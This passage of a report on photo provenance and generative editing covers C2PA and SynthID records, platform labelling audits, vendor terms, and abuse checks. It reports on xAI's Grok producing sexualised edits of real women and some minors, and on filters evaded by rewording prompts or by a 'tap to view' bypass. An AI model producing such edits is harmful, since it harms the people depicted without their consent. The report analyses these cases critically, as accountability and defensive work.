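Apple criticises systems based on C2PA for tying a photo to a public identity, which can endanger photographers in places such as war zones. Some software does create this danger. Writing on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, Mike Masnick described a scenario from the human-rights group WITNESS, in which a film-maker wants to send damaging footage to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA software asked for her name, email address and country during installation. C2PA doesn't require software to expose people this way, though, and the criticism doesn't fit the Pixel 10, whose one-use certificates identify neither the owner nor the individual phone.

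To prevent photos from being linked to the same phone, Google gives each photo a different key, while Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so the signature can't distinguish one phone from another. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Apple's paper requires that this be impossible, and one of Schneier's readers corrected him.

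The protection begins only after Apple develops the negative. Before that, the file can contain hardware identifiers. Another of Schneier's readers quoted an Apple warning that sharing the photo at this stage may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the user had zoomed in. A source in danger who sends the undeveloped file to a newspaper could therefore reveal more than an ordinary photo would. To get the anonymous version, the source has to go online and use Apple's servers. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also criticised this dependence.

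Apple also keeps a private record of which sensor took each developed photo, identified by a number, so that it can withdraw all the photos from a compromised sensor. Apple says the record never includes the pictures and isn't visible to the public. Google says it can't link a Pixel owner's photos to one another. If so, its system protects privacy better than Apple's, but Google presumably can't withdraw all the photos from one hacked phone.

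A user of Reference Image has to trust Apple at nearly every step, because Apple certifies the sensor, supplies the time-stamps, runs the servers, signs the picture and decides which pictures to withdraw. Google has similar power over the Pixel, since it makes the phone and certifies the keys. The difference is that anyone can build a program to check Google's signatures against a published standard.

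One commenter on Schneier's blog worried that someone could hack a journalist's phone to have its evidence withdrawn. Apple can withdraw photos individually, so it could spare those taken before the attack. But the photographer would depend on Apple to make that distinction, and Apple's paper describes no way to appeal.

### Gregory's assessment and the photographed screen

Sam Gregory of WITNESS has campaigned since the early 2010s for cameras that can prove a photo is real. He also worked on the guiding principles for C2PA, and Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls Apple's system "a serious piece of engineering" and the most reliable method yet for showing what a camera captured. He likes that it does this without identifying the photographer or collecting a location, and that Apple can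 withdraw photos when something goes wrong. Apple's secrecy about its scoring model seems defensible to him, because publishing the details would help attackers.

His main technical question is about photographs of screens. Someone could generate a picture of the street on fire, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor in Reference mode. The sensor would correctly sign the light that reached it, and every signature would be valid. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for this, although specialist camera apps for journalists and human-rights workers have done so for some time. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection.

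Apple's scoring model may not help much with a photo of a monitor, because its published purpose is to detect data that didn't come from a real sensor, and such a photo did. Apple could train a model to look for signs of a screen, such as its grid of pixels, but a better monitor or a slightly blurred shot would make those signs harder to find. The Pixel 10's signature has the same limitation. Rechsteiner accurately describes a reference image as proof of where a picture came from, not of whether the scene was real.

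This attack takes more effort than typing a request into Photoshop, and it works best for a distant view or a flat subject. It still matters most for the pictures people would most want to prove authentic. A forger with money and a political motive can afford a good monitor, and the signature would make the fake more convincing than an unsigned one.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI picture without photographing a monitor. He used the camera's multiple exposure mode, which can lay a new shot over a picture already on the memory card. He loaded a raw file that the camera had never authenticated, combined it with a new exposure and got a validly signed photo. Nikon suspended its signing service in September 2025 and withdrew the certificates two months later.

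Horshack didn't have to steal a key or break the encryption, because the camera's normal software signed the finished picture without checking where all of its pixels had come from. A check that the device and the app are genuine, like Google's, would not catch this kind of mistake, because the faulty software would be the genuine version. Apple's design would stop this particular trick, because the sensor signs only what it has just captured and cannot import a stored picture.

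Withdrawing a certificate casts doubt on the genuine photos signed with it, so Nikon's withdrawal affected honest owners too. Apple can instead withdraw trust from a single photo or sensor. It also sends each device a list of withdrawn photos, so the device can check a picture without telling Apple which one its owner is viewing. Apple's system is a clear improvement on the C2PA checkers that ignored Nikon's withdrawal.

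## What happens to the record after sharing

Every record described so far is attached to a particular file, but few viewers receive the file the user saved. The user may send the street photograph to a friend, who posts it on a social network, and a stranger may then find it through a search engine. At each step some company's software may make a new copy, and that company decides whether the copy keeps the record.

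### Sending the photo to a friend

The record is most likely to survive sharing when both people use Google Photos. According to Google, a photo shared in the app keeps its Content Credentials, and the recipient can read them in the "How this was made" panel or in another company's checker. The panel lists the company that signed each record, latest first, as in "Info by Google LLC".

Other ways of sharing a picture are less likely to preserve its record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip Content Credentials. Messaging apps often re-encode pictures, saving them again in a usually smaller form, to use less data. A manifest copied to the new file would fail its hash check, so the app would need to sign a new one for the record to stay valid. Researchers have tested social networks far more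 than messaging apps, so the user can't easily find out beforehand whether the friend will receive a record.

### Audits of social networks

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October of that year. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. Every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click into the video's description to find it.

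Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta, which owns Instagram, regularly failed to label output from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. A second round in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that every platform except Instagram had improved.

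In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026. They asked each for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Of the 17 files they got, 15 carried machine-readable AI signals. They posted the files from an empty account and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

| Audit | Posted | Labelled |
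|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about half; TikTok about a third; Instagram 15 of 105 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads on four platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

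The audits used different files, so their totals aren't strictly comparable, but Instagram seems to have improved. In March, Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Instagram labelled about one in seven files. In September, it labelled all five files from those companies.

All four audits used fully generated pictures and videos, whereas the street photograph is a real photo with a generated part. The two Adobe Firefly files are the nearest comparison, because Photoshop writes the same kind of record. They had valid Content Credentials, but platforms labelled them in only four of seven uploads. Instagram and YouTube apparently put the label only in the post's description, TikTok labelled the video but not the image, and X labelled neither. Google's Gemini files were labelled in all seven uploads. Since the Adobe files also had valid credentials, most of the difference must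 lie in what the platforms checked for.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were missing, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their companies' marks. TikTok consistently attached a signed record of its own AI label to the downloaded files, so platforms can write a record after processing an upload.

The researchers also examined 500 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "police", or with AI-related terms. Among the posts found with the non-AI terms, they identified 43 deepfakes (realistic generated or manipulated scenes that could pass as genuine). Only 14 had a platform's AI label, a much lower rate than in the upload test. This is probably in part because some people remove the record before posting deepfakes or use tools that never write one.

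### What is left of each edit

The next table shows what would remain of the street photograph's records on a platform that removes metadata but leaves the pixels mostly alone.

| Edit | Record in the saved file | After the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander erased in Photoshop with Firefly | C2PA record | At most a copy in Adobe's cloud, if the user stored one |
| Bystander erased with Google's Magic Eraser | C2PA record and IPTC field | Nothing |
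| Smoke added with Google's Reimagine | C2PA record, IPTC field and SynthID | SynthID, usually |
| Frame widened on an iPhone | SynthID, once Apple adds it | SynthID, if the detector can find a mark from so small an edit |

Adobe's cloud backup of the record helps only if the viewer's software checks it, which Google Photos doesn't do. A watermark could lead back to the stored record, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* points out, though the company reading the watermark would also need access to the database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no SynthID watermark in Adobe's files, so Google's detector would find nothing to trace back to the record.

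### Why platforms miss each other's records

Some platforms fail to label a picture because they don't read the kind of record written by the tool that made it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) traces several of the failures in Indicator's March audit to this cause. Meta's image tool wrote only the IPTC field. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the IPTC field, so it did not label Meta's pictures. Instagram appeared to read the IPTC field but not C2PA. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's simpler C2PA records and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

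IPTC recommends that AI tools write both kinds of record. Google Photos does so for its generative edits, and the burden on a vendor is small. Writing both doesn't help on platforms that ignore the records. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

A newer record can also be harder to read than an older one. If a vendor adopted version 2.3 of C2PA to mark the edited region, viewers in Google Photos might get an error message because the app reads only earlier versions.

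Platforms may also misread a record that reaches them intact. In the Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít warns that X may label an ordinary Pixel photo as made with AI when the owner only pressed the shutter. Vít blames platforms for reducing a detailed history to one short label. Meta, by contrast, plans to use the same Pixel records to label Instagram photos as captured with a camera, according to SecurityBrief.

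### Search engines and the SynthID detector

A search engine usually finds the copy that a platform published. If that copy has lost its metadata, the engine can detect the edit only through a watermark.

The public couldn't check for SynthID until November 2025, when Google added a check to its Gemini app, as *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains. In May 2026, Google added the check to its search tools, so people could give a photo to Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, and ask whether AI had made it. 9to5Google reported that these tools also read metadata and that Chrome would get them within weeks. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a separate detection website. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented it as covering Google's AI and tools from industry partners.

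Anyone can now check a picture for the SynthID watermark on Google's website, but the check covers only some companies' images. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs among the companies adopting SynthID. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reported that the website covered four companies when it opened. Accounts differ on Apple. Bell (2026), in *Google's AI detection website is now available*, includes Apple among the companies whose content the site will flag, while Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that Apple's models would work with it "soon". Romero's wording fits Apple's timetable better, since Apple had promised the watermark only for later in the year.

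A negative SynthID result does little to show that a picture is unedited, because a user could have erased a bystander in Photoshop or made an edit too small for SynthID to register. Google also bars bulk queries, which hinders attackers but prevents researchers and newsrooms from checking thousands of pictures.

A viewer who suspects that another company's tool changed a picture may not find a public detector for it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that the publication and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies, including Adobe, in August 2026. Seven companies didn't appear to have a dedicated detector. Of the six detectors they found, only one correctly identified every test image made with its own company's tool. Meta and TikTok were among the companies that introduced detectors that summer, according to EBU Spotlight (2026).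 But viewers rarely know which program changed a picture, so they would have to try one detector after another.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta has had the most public trouble turning an edit record into a label. In February 2024, after considering a Facebook video of President Biden edited to suggest inappropriate behaviour, its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommended that Meta label misleading altered media rather than remove it. In May 2024, Meta began labelling pictures when it detected industry-standard AI signals or when people disclosed AI use (Meta, *Labeling AI Content*, 2025).

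Meta's first label, "Made with AI", soon appeared on real photographs. The photography site PetaPixel used Generative Fill to remove a speck from a photo, and Instagram labelled the result as AI-made, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta says it'll stop slapping "Made with AI" labels*. In a Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledged that minor edits had triggered the label, which surprised many creators, so it changed the wording to "AI info".

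The new wording was vaguer, but lightly retouched photos were still labeled. In September 2024, Meta announced another change to make labels better reflect how much AI was used in a picture. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described the change as a way to make the label seem less like a penalty for photographers who had used an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop.

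Meta puts "AI info" directly on a post if the file's signal shows that AI created the content. If the signal shows that AI only modified it, the label appears only in the post's Options menu. Meta requires users to disclose some realistic AI video and audio, but not images. Under a separate policy for adverts, Meta labels images that people created or edited with other companies' AI tools.

This solved the photographers' problem by hiding the label for all edits. The label goes in the menu whether the user removed a speck from the street photograph or added a fire to the building, because the IPTC value is the same. Meta could have used the size and location of the edit to decide which labels to show, but Adobe doesn't list that information among the contents of its records, so Adobe shares the blame.

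A photographer whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated has few remedies. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels. YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its detection system, but not one that came from a signal it considers more reliable. An error in an editing program's record could therefore be harder to correct than an error by YouTube's detection system.

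### Whether viewers notice and understand

People rarely investigate the labels they see. Meta reported that from 1 to 29 October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" more than a trillion times and users clicked or otherwise acted on it about 60 million times, or roughly once every 17,000 displays. On Facebook the ratio was about one in 15,000. These counts include repeat displays to the same person, and someone can understand a label without clicking on it. They still suggest that very few people will open a menu to look for a notice they don't know is there.

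Experiments on labels that people do see have had mixed results. A review by Rijsbosch and colleagues cites several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. Participants generally wanted platforms to label all AI content. Other studies found that people were confused about what the labels meant, that labels could reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and that unlabelled fakes could gain credibility, as in the headline experiments on the implied truth effect. The review groups Feng and colleagues' 2023 study of provenance records with these more sceptical findings. It also cites a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky, in which deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings.

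Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels reduced belief in the claims made in manipulated media, and the words "manipulated" or "false" worked better than labels that only described how the media was made. A vendor's record can support only the descriptive kind of label. Photoshop can show that a model changed the street photograph, but only the platform sees the caption, so the platform can better judge whether a stronger warning is fair.

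Labels may also give creators a reason to delete the record before posting, because some studies in the review found that labelled posts got less engagement.

### What the vendor still answers for

Adobe can't make X display its record, and it would be unfair to blame Adobe when X omits a label. But Adobe knows that platforms may strip metadata, and a vendor that knows this should choose records that will survive ordinary sharing, write them in every form that platforms read, and regularly check what happens to them on the largest networks. It should also tell users what will happen to the records. Adobe's guidelines forbid users to remove Content Credentials, but users who comply will usually lose the credentials anyway when they post to a social network.

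Platforms bear more of the blame for the labels they fail to show. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, replied in effect that platforms had the talent to label content but not the will. Instagram's large improvement in the six months between March and September supports Quinn, because it suggests that the task was never especially hard. His criticism doesn't apply to detecting deepfakes whose makers have removed every signal, which is a much harder problem.

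A company that owns both the tool and the platform can't shift responsibility from one to the other. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's image tool didn't seem to attach Content Credentials. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta attach them to content its tools create and write rules for preserving provenance. Meta later described three of the Board's recommendations as partially implemented. The Board judged that insufficient in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, which is fair, at least for pictures from Meta's own tools.

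Google has the fewest excuses, because it controls an editor, a watermark, a browser, a video platform and the search engine that many people would use to check a picture. It has made progress. YouTube failed to label much of Google's own AI output in October 2025 but labelled the Gemini video in September 2026, and Google's search tools can now check a photo on request. But Google announced SynthID for Reimagine edits, not for Magic Eraser, so someone can erase a bystander in Google Photos without leaving anything for those tools to find. Google could close that gap on its own by watermarking the whole photo after every generative edit.

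## Forbidding misuse and enforcing the ban

A label shows viewers that a model changed the street photograph, but it doesn't stop the user from posting a lie about the street or humiliating the bystander. To prevent such misuse, vendors rely on terms of use that forbid it. They look for people who break the rules and cut off their access.

### What the three companies forbid

Adobe lists forbidden uses in its user guidelines and sets out who is responsible for what in its *Generative AI Product Specific Terms* (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a single list that applies to every product that refers to it. Apple has a short page of usage terms for its Apple Intelligence features, which supplements its software licence.

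| | Adobe | Google | Apple Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No spreading of deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm" | No fraud, scams or other deceptive actions; no misleading claims about elections or harmful health practices "in order to deceive" | Apple may restrict "fraudulent" use |
| Sexual images | No pornography or explicit nudity | No sexually explicit content or non-consensual intimate imagery | No specific rule |
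| Impersonation | Forbidden as deceptive or harmful behaviour | Forbidden if undisclosed and meant to deceive | No specific rule |
| Real people | No violation of privacy or publicity rights | No violation of privacy; no use of biometric data without legally required consent | The user must obey the law |

Adobe forbids users to "disseminate" deceptive content that could cause harm. Someone who adds smoke to a photo of a building and keeps the picture private hasn't broken this rule. Posting the picture as an obvious joke is also fine, but posting it with a caption about a fire probably isn't, even if nobody panics.

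Lies without a clear victim are harder to judge. If the user erases the bystander and posts the photo as proof that everyone obeyed a curfew, the picture misleads people, but Adobe would have to decide what harm could follow. A holiday photo with the crowds removed is misleading too, and Adobe seems to permit it. That is sensible, since a ban on every vanity edit would have to be enforced against a large share of its customers.

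Adobe's licensing terms for business customers contain a much broader ban. They forbid creating, uploading or sharing content that is "illegal, false, misleading, obscene" (Adobe, 2026). Read literally, this would rule out a film poster showing an invented scene, which Adobe can't intend, because advertising agencies and film studios buy Photoshop to make such pictures. A rule this broad gives Adobe a reason to act against almost any customer and leaves customers with little idea of what to avoid.

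Google's rules usually depend on intent. Google forbids misrepresenting generated content as the work of a human alone, but only "in order to deceive", and it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. A user who posts the smoky street without a caption has made no claim about its origin, so this clause may not apply, though the general ban on deceptive actions might.

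In December 2024, Google rewrote its policy to name non-consensual intimate imagery. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the rewrite added no new rules and didn't change enforcement. Adobe doesn't name this kind of imagery, but it bans all explicit nudity, whether or not the person shown consented. A picture of the bystander in a bikini isn't explicit nudity, so Adobe would have to rely on its rules about privacy or harm to others.

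Apple has the least detailed rules. It reserves the right to restrict "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use". Most of the factors it lists for judging this, such as volume, frequency and system demand, concern server load, so a single malicious edit would not fit them well. Its terms for Creator Studio, a subscription that includes the image editor Pixelmator Pro, are a little more specific. They forbid prompts that users know, or should know, will generate "unlawful, harmful" or infringing content.

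### The checks in order

If the user selects the bystander in the street photograph and asks the model to put her in a bikini, the vendor has several chances to stop the edit or respond to it.

A vendor can start by checking the typed request. Software can compare the words with a list or use a model to judge their meaning, and Adobe reserves the right to block input that it believes breaks its terms, the law or someone's rights. This check takes little computing power because it runs before the picture is made. It is also the easiest to get around, as The Verge's testers found when they described covered corpses to Google's Reimagine. Strict filters also block innocent requests. MacSparky's *Apple’s Image Playground* describes a test version that tightly restricted pictures of real people and would not draw a Mac mini, one of Apple's own computers. A removal tool such as Clean Up has no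 typed request to check.

The vendor can also examine the uploaded photo, as Google did in 2023 when Magic Editor refused to edit ID cards. Checking uploads for nudity works well against face swaps, in which the user supplies one person's face and another person's nude body. It does not protect the bystander, who is fully dressed in the upload. Detectors also perform unevenly across skin tone and sex, so Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested apps with images of men and women with light and dark skin (*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, 2026).

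A check on the finished picture is harder to evade than a check on the request, because it doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Adobe says it may screen output and block it before delivery. Detection helps only if the software then refuses to show the picture. In *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that scrutinises large technology companies, researchers used an app called AI Dress Up to undress a woman in a test photo. The app recognised adult content and blurred the result, but let users reveal it with a "tap to view" option.

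Human reviewers come next. Adobe says it may review prompts, inputs and results automatically and manually. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use Gemini models in their own software, automated systems scan for violations, and staff look at projects with repeated suspicious activity. A person can notice patterns that a filter misses, such as one user putting dozens of different women in bikinis, but by then the user probably has the pictures.

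If the vendor confirms a violation, it can act against the account. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a notice to the user, possible restrictions after repeated violations, and an appeal. The restrictions can apply to the whole Google account, which may also hold the user's email and photo library. Adobe can disable an account for any violation, and its product terms let it end access to generative features without notice. Neither Adobe document describes an appeal. Apple can suspend or end access to its AI features.

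The last step is a report to the authorities. Adobe says it may send material that exploits minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. It says nothing similar about material that exploits adults, so the bystander would have to go to the police herself.

### When the vendor sees nothing

Some generative editing tools run entirely on the user's device, such as the version of Photoshop's Remove tool that uses a local model. The vendor can build filters into these tools but can't see how people use them.

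| Check | Editing on the vendor's servers | Editing on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Works | Works if the program includes a filter |
| Uploaded photo | Works | Works if the program includes a detector |
| Finished picture | Works | Works if the program includes a detector |
| Human review | Works | Only after someone reports the picture |
| Account closure | Works | Only after a report that identifies the user |
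| Report to authorities | Works | Only after someone reports the picture |

When a filter runs on the user's device, the vendor can't count failed attempts, so a user can rephrase a request a hundred times without anyone noticing. A skilled user can also alter the program to remove the filter, which is even easier with the downloadable models that many open-source editors use.

Apple has moved in the other direction, from the device to servers. In 2024, Image Playground generated its previews on the device, according to MacRumors' *Apple Unveils 'Image Playground' On-Device AI Image Generator* (2024). 9to5Mac reported that with iOS 27, Clean Up, Extend, Spatial Reframing and Image Playground rely on models on servers. That makes stronger checks possible, but it doesn't mean that Apple's staff can look at the pictures. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers that develop its reference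 images, to process personal data without seeing it. If photo edits run there as well, software could still refuse a request, but nobody at Apple could review it afterwards.

### The privacy cost and the 2024 protest

Any check that requires the vendor to see users' pictures also exposes the pictures of honest users. Adobe's customers objected to such access in 2024, when the company updated the terms for Creative Cloud, its suite of photo and video programs. Digital Trends' *Adobe clarifies new AI terms and conditions after high-profile users revolt* reported that the new terms let Adobe access users' content "through both automated and manual methods" for purposes such as content review. Users couldn't open their programs, uninstall them or contact customer support until they accepted. The director Duncan Jones complained that he was in the middle of making a movie and that paying for Photoshop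 gave Adobe no right to the work.

Adobe replied that the policy was many years old and that it had only added clarifying examples. It said it needed access to run cloud features and act against prohibited content, and that it didn't view files stored on users' own devices. The next day, it added that customers owned their work and that it didn't train Firefly on their content. It also said it had increased human moderation because of the "explosion of Generative AI", and that its software screened for spam and child sexual abuse material.

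These answers dealt with ownership and training better than with confidentiality. A director with an unreleased film, or a lawyer with photographs of an injured client, may object to a stranger seeing the pictures even if Adobe claims no rights in them. The promise about local files no longer helps once the user sends a picture to Adobe's servers, as much of Photoshop's generative editing requires. Adobe now tells users not to enter sensitive personal information, such as health records, into generative features that it didn't design for such material. That is prudent, but it leaves people who handle such pictures unable to use some of the software they pay for.

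The protest also shows how hard it would be to enforce a ban on deception more strictly. To judge whether the street photograph misleads anyone, Adobe would have to know what happened on the street and where the picture will appear. Most customers would find that far more intrusive than the clause they protested against. A better compromise would be automatic checks that store nothing unless they find something serious, with human review only of those cases.

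### Grok on X

In December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, would undress people in photos. They prompted it to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Tech Transparency Project reports that some of the pictures showed minors in minimal clothing.

Estimates of the scale vary. Daffalla and colleagues cite a peak of 6,700 images an hour. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, estimates 3.5 million victims, mostly women and children, but links to a Politico report whose URL mentions 3 million deepfakes in 11 days. One person may appear in many images, so the number of images doesn't give the number of victims. Three million images in 11 days would average about 11,400 an hour, well above the supposed peak. The estimates probably used different definitions of a sexualised image, so the exact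 total is uncertain, but the scale of the abuse was clearly enormous.

X responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it would stop Grok from editing people into bikinis and other revealing outfits. The paywall was a poor safety measure. It presumably reduced the number of pictures and tied each user to a payment, but it also meant X was charging for a feature people were using for abuse. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. Apple warned xAI that it would remove Grok from the App Store, and approved an update only after xAI added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese news report.

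The later restrictions had some effect, but xAI still supplied at least one other app with a model that would undress people in photos. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, reports that researchers tried to undress women in uploaded photos with Grok's iPhone and Android apps, and both refused. Uncensored AI, an app that sent its requests to xAI, generated a topless image when asked. Its developer told the researchers that "we had no idea" Grok could produce such content, and tightened the settings.

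Musk's companies controlled the systems that handled the photo, the request and the result, so X had none of the excuses available to a vendor whose editing tools run on the user's device. The companies restricted the feature only after a public outcry. In November 2026, according to Sherman, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over its handling of sexualised images on Grok.

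### Nudify apps and the companies that sell them

Apple and Google also decide which editing tools from other companies their stores offer. They review the apps and take up to 30 per cent of what users pay inside them. Both ban sexual content, and Google specifically bans apps that claim to undress people. Three audits in 2026 still found many apps that could undress people.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | Apps that made sexualised images | Apps removed afterwards |
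|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | Top search results for terms such as "nudify", and apps from a list by the broadcaster CNBC | Google 55, Apple 47 | Google 31; Apple 28, by its own count |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | Top ten results for each of seven search terms | Google 20 of 49, Apple 18 of 46 | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| Daffalla and colleagues, May | 155 face-swap apps | 109 of 155 | Not reported |

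Together, the January apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though many people must have used them for other things. The Tech Transparency Project also counted bikini pictures as failures and searched for terms likely to lead to the worst apps, so its figures don't show how common the problem is among photo apps in general.

Daffalla and colleagues give better evidence on that point, because they searched only for "face swap" and tested only with nude bodies. They tried four swaps in each app, using AI-generated faces and bodies. If an app failed with a vague error, they repeated the swap with clothed pictures to tell a safety block from a broken feature. They found no safeguard in 80 per cent of the iPhone apps and 59 per cent of the Android apps. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, another 16 apps refused only some attempts,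 which leaves 30 that refused them all.

None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, and most had no specific ban on such use in their terms. Apple and Google therefore can't identify these apps from their descriptions, but they could by running the same four swaps before approving an app. Three researchers tested 155 apps by hand, so companies of this size have little reason to call such testing too expensive.

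The stores also promoted some of the apps. In April, Tech Transparency Project found that Apple and Google ran adverts for nudify apps in search results, and that their search boxes suggested terms that led to more of them. It counted 31 apps rated suitable for minors. Google replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store, which is a fair answer about the ratings but doesn't explain the adverts.

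EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general in May to take legal action against Apple and Google. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney demanded in July that Apple remove eight apps and Google five.

On 16 October, Apple changed its rules for developers. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes the change as aimed at both harmful content and deceptive app review. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), developers must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Under a separate rule, developers who show Apple's reviewers a harmless app and switch on a nudify feature after approval can lose their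 place in Apple's developer programme.

Sherman, who campaigns against such apps, calls the new rules a minimum and points out that Apple already prohibited the apps. In November, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps that could make such deepfakes. The rule against hidden features should help with these apps, but it won't help with most of the face-swap apps in the May audit, which openly offer a general tool and don't check what users do with it. For those, the duty to prevent abusive images matters more, and Apple will have to test whether the apps meet it.

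### Why filters catch nudity better than lies

Daffalla and colleagues point out that undressing features use the same inpainting technique as Photoshop's Generative Fill. In one of the apps that Tech Transparency Project tested, the user highlighted a woman's clothes and typed an instruction, just as a Photoshop user would to remove a bystander from a photo. The difference between a respectable editor and a nudify app is largely whether the vendor checks for abuse.

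A filter can check for nudity because nudity is visible in the picture, but a lie usually depends on something outside the picture. Suppose two people erase the same bystander from the same street photograph, one to tidy a picture for an album and the other to create false evidence that the street was empty during a curfew. The software receives the same photo, selection and request from both, so no filter can treat them differently. The second person makes the false claim later, in a caption written in another program.

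A filter also can't tell whether a person in a nude photograph consented to it. But a vendor of everyday photo software can refuse all nudity because few customers need it, whereas refusing all removals would make Clean Up useless.

This advantage does not extend to bikinis. A swimwear company has good reason to generate one, but a user who puts a colleague in one is harassing her. Several apps in the April audit refused to make a woman topless but agreed to put her in a bikini. The maker of one of them, Kindroid, defended this by saying that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". That defense ignores what the edit does to the woman in the photo, even if the definition is standard. X's eventual rule against putting people in revealing outfits is better because it is based on the change to a real person's clothing as well as on how much skin the result shows.

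Vendors can stop a few kinds of deception by refusing the edit, when the object in the image makes the purpose clear. Google, for example, used to refuse to edit ID cards and receipts. People seldom have an innocent reason to alter a photographed receipt. For other kinds of deception, vendors depend on reports. Adobe provides an email address for them, but the person reporting a deceptive photograph has to know that it came from Photoshop, and a social network may already have stripped the record that would have shown this.

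### Whether terms of use make the user responsible

Adobe tells users that they are "solely responsible" for what they put into its generative tools and how they use the results. Apple makes its users responsible for obeying the law. Kindroid's maker, defending the bikini picture, said its users bear "sole responsibility" for the content they seek to generate.

Holding the user responsible for deceptive captions is mostly fair, because the user knows what happened and chooses what to tell people, while the vendor knows neither. Adobe divides liability in a similar way. It will defend some business customers against claims that Firefly's output infringes copyright, privacy or certain other rights, up to $10,000 per output or claim. It excludes claims that arise from "the context in which the Output is used", which leaves customers responsible for what they use the picture to say.

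The argument is much weaker for sexual edits. A contract between Adobe and its customer can settle which of them pays, but it can't settle what either owes a bystander who never agreed to it. Adobe asks people who have a dispute with a user over uploaded content to resolve it directly with that user, but the bystander probably doesn't know who the user is.

Terms of use also do little to prevent misuse when the software readily produces what they forbid. The DreamFace app banned sexually explicit content in its terms, yet made a topless video on request in January. By April it no longer did so. The developer of AI Dress Up released a stricter Android version within days of hearing from the researchers. These changes to the software suggest that the developers could have prevented this abuse all along.

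Since October 2026, developers have risked removal from Apple's App Store if their apps let users make non-consensual intimate images, whatever the apps' terms say about users' responsibility. Apple should hold Image Playground to the same standard and write the ban into its usage terms, which still don't mention such images.

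## Open-source editors and downloadable models

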